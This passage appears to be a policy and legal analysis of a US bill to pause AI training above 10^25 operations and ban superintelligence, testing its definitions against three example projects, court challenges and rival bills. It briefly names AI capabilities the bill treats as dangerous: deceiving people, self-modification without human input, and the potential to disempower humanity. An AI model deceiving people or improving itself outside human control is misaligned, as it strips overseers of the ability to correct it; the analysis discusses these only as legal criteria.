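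The sponsors also want to punish attempts to violate or circumvent the law. American criminal law usually requires purpose for an attempt, even when recklessness is enough for the completed offence. If investigators found a half-trained system that had already used more than 10^25 operations, prosecutors could charge its developers with training it during the pause or, later, without authorisation. If the system was still below the threshold, prosecutors might have to use emails and research plans to prove what the developers were trying to build, as they would under TsviBT's proposal.

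### Three projects under the bill

GPT-6 Astra, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and a university team's experiments on self-improving AI would raise quite different questions.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Protein-structure model | University team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it above 10^25 operations? | Almost certainly | Probably not | No |
| Does it exceed people across most domains? | Disputed | No | No |
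| Could it destroy or disempower humanity? | Probably not, but hard to test | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Does it have a precursor characteristic? | Probably | Depends on "uplift" | Probably |

The pause would clearly cover Astra. Jensen Huang said that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of that speed, together they would pass 10^25 operations in about three days. Because OpenAI has already released Astra, customers could apparently keep using it. But OpenAI could not fine-tune it, even to correct a safety problem, unless the bill made an exception for such fixes.

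It is less clear whether Astra is superintelligence. Under the wording of 3 September, Greg Brockman's remarks about AGI would have been close to an admission that it is, since a system that qualifies as AGI matches people. Under the later wording, he could call Astra AGI and still deny that it exceeds people. Experts would disagree about this in court, as they did when Astra came out.

The precursor clause is a bigger problem for OpenAI. The company has already classified Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", and Sanders and Casar list unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities that the department would ensure are removed. Hacking is not among the three characteristics that Roll Call names, but a prosecutor could try to show that Astra can deceive people or help design a weapon. The prosecutor could also point to the use of such models in AI research, since Casar said the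 bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". OpenAI could answer that its researchers still direct the work.

Most of the bill shouldn't apply to the protein-structure model, because it exceeds people in only one domain and probably needs too little computing power to fall under the pause. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. But if the secretary lowered the threshold by a factor of three each year, the pause would cover models trained with that much computing power after a little more than two years.

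The model could also help someone check whether an altered toxin would still fold into a working shape. Biologists, and then an official, would have to judge whether this amounts to "uplift". A strict judgment could make the model illegal, even though Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

Suppose the university team trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, then lets it rewrite parts of its own training program and measures whether the next version improves. The first training run takes 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. The model is clearly not a superintelligence, but it modifies its own functions, which is one of the precursor characteristics, and Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement.

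Common Dreams explains that term as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without human input". Under that description, the team might stay legal by having a student approve each change. If the words "modify its own functions" apply on their own, the student's approval may make no difference. The bill could then cover even a chess program, as Schuett's definition of self-improvement could. Officials would have to say whether the clause applies only to systems above some minimum level of ability.

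It is also unclear whether the team's leader could go to prison. As a professor, she is not a company decision-maker, and a university employee may not count as "unaffiliated". Her grant application probably discusses the dangers of self-improving AI, so she could not say that she was unaware of them, but she could argue that the risk from such a small model was not substantial. She would have a better defence if she only proved theorems about self-improvement, since the ban covers developing and distributing systems. Publishing the program's code might count as distribution, and would raise the free-speech questions from the encryption cases.

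### Which parts a court might strike down

The pause is the part of the bill most likely to survive a vagueness challenge, because a developer can calculate whether it applies. The approval system would probably survive one too, because courts tolerate vaguer wording in business regulation.

Courts would apply a stricter test to a 20-year prison sentence for developing superintelligence. The comparison with human cognition gives a jury a benchmark, like the one the Supreme Court approved in the case about noise outside a school. But the jury in that case could find out what was normal at the school. There is no agreed list of domains in which a jury could compare an AI with humans. The clause on disempowering humanity is even weaker when the system is unfinished, because applying it would require the kind of guesswork the Court rejected in *Johnson v. United States*.

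The recklessness requirement would help the government somewhat in defending the law. It protects people who had no reason to see a risk, but not an engineer who knows what her model can do and can't tell whether a court will call that superintelligence. Judges might also read the law narrowly to avoid striking it down, as the Supreme Court did when prosecutors used the chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond. They could decide, for example, that Congress did not mean to include chess programs when it banned AI that modifies its own functions.

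The department could remove much of the doubt by writing rules that list the domains, specify the tests and define how much help with a weapon counts as uplift.

### Supporters and opponents

Most people who commented on the bill argued about whether to have a ban and said little about how to define superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was an "existential catastrophe". Their reasons would support almost any law that stopped work on superintelligence, however it defined the term.

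The main criticism comes from Daniel Castro of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), who called it a "profound mistake" to ban advances in AI, which could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs. He was responding to the bill as announced on 3 September, when its definition still covered AI that merely matched people. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Whether it would slow medical research depends partly on the drafting, since a broad reading of "uplift" could stop useful biological models that a narrow reading would allow.

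Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence development abroad. A better definition of superintelligence would not answer the objection that China would continue developing it.

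Ball's prediction that legislators would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 is the most relevant criticism of the wording. The pause would do almost exactly that, since GPT-6 Astra could stay on the market because OpenAI had released it in time, but a successor would have to wait, whether or not it was dangerous. The sponsors would say this is the purpose of a pause and that OpenAI could apply for approval once the rules existed.

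### Other bills and other triggers

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 as S. 2938, also defines superintelligence. According to Congress Docket's paraphrase, the term covers AI capable of "long-term autonomous operation" and "superhuman cognitive performance". Because the definition requires autonomy, it would exclude a system that answered every question better than any expert but could not carry out a long project alone. Sanders and Casar's wording might make that system illegal.

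Hawley and Blumenthal's bill can work with an uncertain definition because it would not ban every system that meets it. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days and would fine developers that failed to comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The energy secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. Requiring approval would protect the threshold from a hostile secretary better than letting the secretary alone adjust it each year, but it would also make the threshold slower to update.

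Six months before he introduced the ban, Sanders had proposed a law with a physical trigger, the construction of data centres. His bill of 25 March 2026, S. 4214, would stop construction until Congress had passed legislation to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to congress.wiki's summary, the bill would apply to building or upgrading large AI data centres, and the new laws would have to require federal safety reviews, worker and environmental protections, and the consent of local communities. The Department of Energy could inspect the sites and demand records.

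An inspector can tell whether a company is building a data centre without knowing anything about its models or aims. But construction is a poor guide to danger. The bill would stop construction of a data centre intended for ordinary chatbots or drug research, while letting OpenAI train Astra's successor in its existing data centres. Leahy and Alfour argued against data-centre bans in their essay for ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. The falling cost of training GPT-2, which they cite, helps explain why. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, two years from now a data centre with no added chips could train a model that would require nine times its computing power today.

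Other members of Congress have avoided defining superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require audits that depend on a developer's revenue and resources, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would still have to decide what was imminent and catastrophic, but they would judge a particular company's conduct, and the company could continue its other work. The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems.

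### "Super intelligence" in government documents

In his speech to the United Nations, the day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump also said that he had directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, because "artificial" made it sound fake. Under this usage, "super intelligence" could refer to any AI system, including one as simple as a spam filter.

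This would not change the meaning of a statute that has its own definition of "artificial superintelligence," but it could make evidence of a company's aims harder to interpret. A contractor that promised to develop "super intelligence" for a federal agency might only have copied the wording of the agency's form. Investigators who search documents for the term would find many more harmless projects, and a company with a forbidden aim would have an innocent explanation for using it.

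### Where the bill stood after the elections

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in early November, around the time of the congressional elections. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would also require companies to get a license before releasing new models, which Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out.

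Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original House sponsor of the bill, wrote that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1". On 22 November, after Wang's warning, she said that action "can't wait until 2027". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs and could change the definition.
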